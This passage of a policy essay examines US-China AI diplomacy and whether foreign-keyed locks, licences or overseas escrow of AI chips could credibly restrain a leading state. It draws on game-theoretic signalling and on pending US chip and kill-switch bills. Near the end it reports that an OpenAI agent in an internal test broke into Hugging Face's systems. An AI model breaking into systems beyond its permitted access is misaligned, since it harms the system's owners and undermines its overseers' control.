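The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier point. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports that officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that the two presidents agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the Geneva meeting produced no meaningful progress, and foreign-ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

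Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new government dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In September, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

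The presidents endorsed a communication channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit later that month and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) cites a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that time was very short, so the two delegations mostly stated their positions and left specific problems for November. It also notes that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the delegations may not always have been discussing the same thing.

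When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The announced results of these meetings include no limit on chips or training runs, no inspections and no exchange of keys. The incident channel could still help a later agreement on locks, because a state whose chips had stopped reporting would need a quick way to explain why.

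Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification tools that both countries trust. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with the relevant authorities and companies.

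The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Both governments could begin that work before agreeing on whose chips to lock, or how many.

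## What the leader gives up, and what accepting the locks tells a rival

A leader that accepted foreign keys would let another government decide whether much of its AI could run. Engineers can make this easier to accept in several ways, but most of those ways give the leader back some of the freedom its rival wanted it to lose.

### What the locks cost, and what it costs to soften them

The veto would cover civilian and military work together, because both use the same chips and often the same companies. Patell and Guest mention recent Defense Department awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Exempting military sites and letting ordinary services run from an approved list would leave out the sites that worry the rival most, and a model approved for business use can also help to plan an attack. The rival would not consider it safe to exempt companies either.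 Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A shutdown would hurt most in a crisis, when the leader's forces would need their computers and the rival would have the strongest reason to refuse a licence. The United States already locks its most important weapons. Its nuclear warheads have permissive action links, which block a launch without authorisation. But Patell and Guest point out that these links stop an individual, but not the military as a whole, from using a weapon.

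Longer licences would protect the leader from a sudden shutdown, but they would also give it more time to compute after the rival refused to renew them. The table uses the earlier example of 15 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that the locks only switch chips on and off, and that every chip received a new licence just before the rival refused the next one.

| Length of licence | Training runs of 10^26 operations the leader could still complete |
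|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 |
| 1 week | 36 |
| 30 days | About 160 |
| 90 days | About 470 |

With a 90-day licence, the leader could sit out most crises, and the rival's refusal would come too late to stop almost anything.

The leader could not defend the rival's signing centre from hackers, because the centre is abroad. Hackers might not even need to break into it. Patell and Guest, discussing weapons that lock or unlock in response to a signal, suggest that blocking a signal may often be easier than forging one. Because the licences expire, a third state could stop the leader's chips just by keeping new licences from arriving. The leader could ask for a backup signing centre in a neutral country, but the leader might then pressure that country whenever the rival refused to sign a licence.

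The locks would use some of the leader's computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting flexHEG's links between chips would take 3%, which is 450,000 H100-equivalents of the leader's stock. Encrypting memory traffic would take 11%, or 1.65 million, more than China's whole known stock. The leader could leave the memory unencrypted, but that would make an attack easier for anyone who opened the enclosure. Enclosures that destroy their contents could also misfire. If one in a thousand did so each year, the leader would lose 15,000 accelerators annually. Less sensitive sensors would reduce misfires but also make it easier to drill into the enclosure undetected.

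Key holders could also use their power to bargain over unrelated matters. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a full shutdown would waste $720 million of computing a day, not counting losses to the businesses that depend on it. A rival could ask for trade concessions in return for its signature, and so could a neutral custodian if the chips also needed the custodian's signature. Aarne and Petrie count some of this bargaining power as a benefit, but Patell and Guest worry that once the United States can make binding commitments about AI, adversaries may coerce it into commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

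A guaranteed baseline, under which approved models always run, would limit the blackmail, but it would also protect some of the capability the rival fears. At the speeds in the earlier example, 15 million chips could run about 15 million copies of an approved model with a trillion weights. If that model were good at AI research, the leader could keep all those copies working on it, and no key holder could switch them off.

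Patell and Guest argue that restraint benefits the leader by lowering the risk of a very destructive war, so it is not simply a gift to adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. But they think today's United States is very unlikely to give up sovereignty as fundamentally as their more speculative proposals require, and they do not think it obvious that it should.

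### Why paying a high price proves little

Patell and Guest use a small game to show why a rival shouldn't take the leader's willingness to make these sacrifices as evidence of good intentions. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal by making some sacrifice. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack early. If it waits, the leader gains an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

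Suppose an early war costs the leader 30, and using the advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The table applies Patell and Guest's categories to chip locks, with a cost of 40 in each of the first four rows.

| Kind of commitment | When the leader pays | Example | What an aggressive leader still gains by betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Fitting locks to old chips | 100 |
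| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Slower chips, years of inspections | 100 |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation, refused licences | 60 |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | 60 |
| Foreclosure | It can't break its promise | A lock that nobody can open or bypass | Nothing |

The first two rows fail because the leader gives up the 40 whatever it chooses later, so the loss does not affect that choice. A rival also cannot tell from the loss whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. To avoid an early war, a restrained leader would give up as much as 30. An aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it also expects to collect the 100 later. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would.

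Tying hands can work only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize. With a penalty of 100 or more, even an aggressive leader would keep its promise. It would still accept the arrangement, because keeping the promise is better for it than an early war. Since both kinds of leader would accept, the rival would learn nothing about the leader's aims, although it would have less need to know them.

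Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader fears that the rival will catch up, and so prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused. If the penalty is large enough, such a leader refuses to sign, and the refusal reveals that it is aggressive. I would treat a refusal to accept chip locks as only weak evidence of aggression, because the game leaves out the risks of hacking, blackmail and shutdown, any of which could deter a leader with no aggressive plans.

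Locks can serve two of these purposes at once. A leader that openly broke its promise would lose its licences, and the months it then spent rebuilding would give the rival time to protect itself. Suppose the lost licences are worth 40 and the delay cuts the prize from 100 to 35. An aggressive leader would then be 5 worse off breaking its promise than keeping it, though neither effect alone would have been enough to deter it.

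### Whether the locks still bind a stronger leader

The calculation must still give the same result after AI has made the leader richer and more powerful. If the prize grew to 500 and the penalty stayed at 40, the penalty would matter little to an aggressive leader.

Locks have an advantage over a fixed sum of money because the stock of accelerators that the leader would lose by defecting grows with its power, as long as every new one carries a lock. But as the leader's AI improves, it could also help engineers find flaws in the locks or prepare new masks. And locking the chips wouldn't undo results they had already produced, such as a weapon design. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about using flexHEG to keep AI systems from acquiring particularly threatening abilities, since general research by permitted systems might still produce something useful for attacking a rival.

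The leader's government may also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a signal that would otherwise work fails if the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive exceeds the harm the rival would suffer from early war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will tolerate a chance of up to 10%.

A rival should give the leader no credit for spending money on a lock that the leader's own chip company could later remove with new firmware. A cheaper lock built into the silicon, with foreign inspectors in the factories to catch unlocked chips, would be worth much more to the rival if it were likely to hold for five years.

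The offer could alarm the rival. Patell and Guest discuss adding oversight to Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most secret projects, and warn that doing so might suggest that new AI-derived weapons were close. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. A sudden offer to lock 15 million chips would be much stronger evidence. The leader would do better to make the offer before anyone thought it was close to such an advantage.

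### How much reassurance an unsure rival needs

All this assumes the rival is sure the leader will get an overwhelming advantage. A less certain rival may need only partial reassurance, as Patell and Guest argue.

An example using their 10% threshold shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the leader would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it to dominate others. Multiplied together, these give a 15% risk of domination, which is high enough to justify an early war that would reliably prevent it. Locks with an even chance of holding would halve the risk to 7.5%, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain on all three points, the same locks would leave a 50% risk, and locks would need at least a 90% chance of holding to prevent an attack.

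Sabotage is harder to prevent than war because it does the rival less harm. Suppose a cyberattack on the leader's data centres would reliably stop the project and do the rival a fiftieth of the harm of being dominated. The rival would then tolerate at most a 2% risk of domination before attacking, and even the unsure rival would need the locks to hold about 87% of the time to refrain from sabotage.

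The locks may not have to last forever, though. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up in AI or find some other source of strength. It would then need reassurance only until that happened.

### Keeping the chips in another country

Patell and Guest also suggest that the leader place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. Money is a poor choice because the leader could wait until it got the money back and then attack, or grow too rich to miss it. They speculate about using things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

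Accelerators are more promising, because the leader can use them from a distance. It could house many of its chips in a country it had little control over, and train and run its models there over the network. This arrangement could continue indefinitely. If the leader broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

If a host country guarded the chips and could switch off their power, it would not need a lock that withstands the chips' maker. The leader's engineers also could not practise opening the machines at leisure. The leader might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The leader would therefore have to strike the host and the rival at once, which Patell and Guest consider harder than striking the rival alone.

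To keep no more chips at home than the 1.1 million in Chinese hands, the leader would have to send 13.9 million of its 15 million abroad. At about a kilowatt each, they would need 14 gigawatts, roughly twice Switzerland's average electricity consumption, so several hosts would have to share them. The leader would also have to keep sending more as its stock grew. If the stock doubled in nine months and all the new chips stayed at home, the share held abroad would fall from 93% to 46%.

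Escrow also does little to stop a single training run. The 1.1 million chips left at home could complete 10^26 operations in less than three days. Training the model abroad wouldn't solve this, because the leader could download the finished weights before the host seized anything. The host might also copy the weights. Locks would protect the leader's secrets better, since its most valuable models could stay in its own buildings. The two methods could be combined, with most of the chips kept abroad to limit the leader's total computing power and locks on the rest to limit training runs.

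### China's questions about the H20

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests how governments and chipmakers react to foreign control of chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened accelerator, for China to comply with American export rules. The American government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

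David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied on 5 August in a company post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He said that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He accepted features that the owner chooses to use, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. A rival's key on the leader's chips would not give the owner that choice, at least where the owner is a company.

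Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993. The government planned to split a copy of each chip's key between two federal agencies so that police with legal authority could listen in. Like a lock on AI chips, the arrangement was supposed to keep working even if the chip's owner tried to defeat it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still keep the encryption.

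Both sides had other motives. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials later discouraged purchases of the H20. Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China. The cases also differ because China suspected a hidden lock, whereas the leader and its rival would negotiate theirs openly. Even so, China objected strongly to a control it only suspected, in imported chips its companies could decline to buy, while the leader would have to accept a real one in nearly all of its own chips.

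### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers want Americans to have more control over chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would let companies track chips through facility inspections, company attestations or signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

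The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill does not cover chips that stay in the country, which are the ones a rival would most want to check.

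One of the other bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. A Congress considering such restrictions is unlikely to allow millions of accelerators to go to countries Washington can't control.

Nvidia has become more willing to help with tracking, though tracking chips is much less drastic than being able to shut them down. On 30 November it said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for American government audits.

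Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review of plans for a bill in the new year that would go further, Newsroom America reported. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Depending on the details, such a law could create much of what a foreign-held key would need, though nothing in the reported plan would give another country a key.

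A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with AI systems inside the United States. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

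The bill would do little to reassure a rival, even if it passed. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Both the duty and the order could therefore fail to cover a model that the armed forces or a company kept for internal use. The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it either, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing.

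The bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. A rival would be at least as afraid of an AI system that did exactly what the American government intended, which the bill does not address. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, but Washington would have no reason to issue one against a system that it was using itself.
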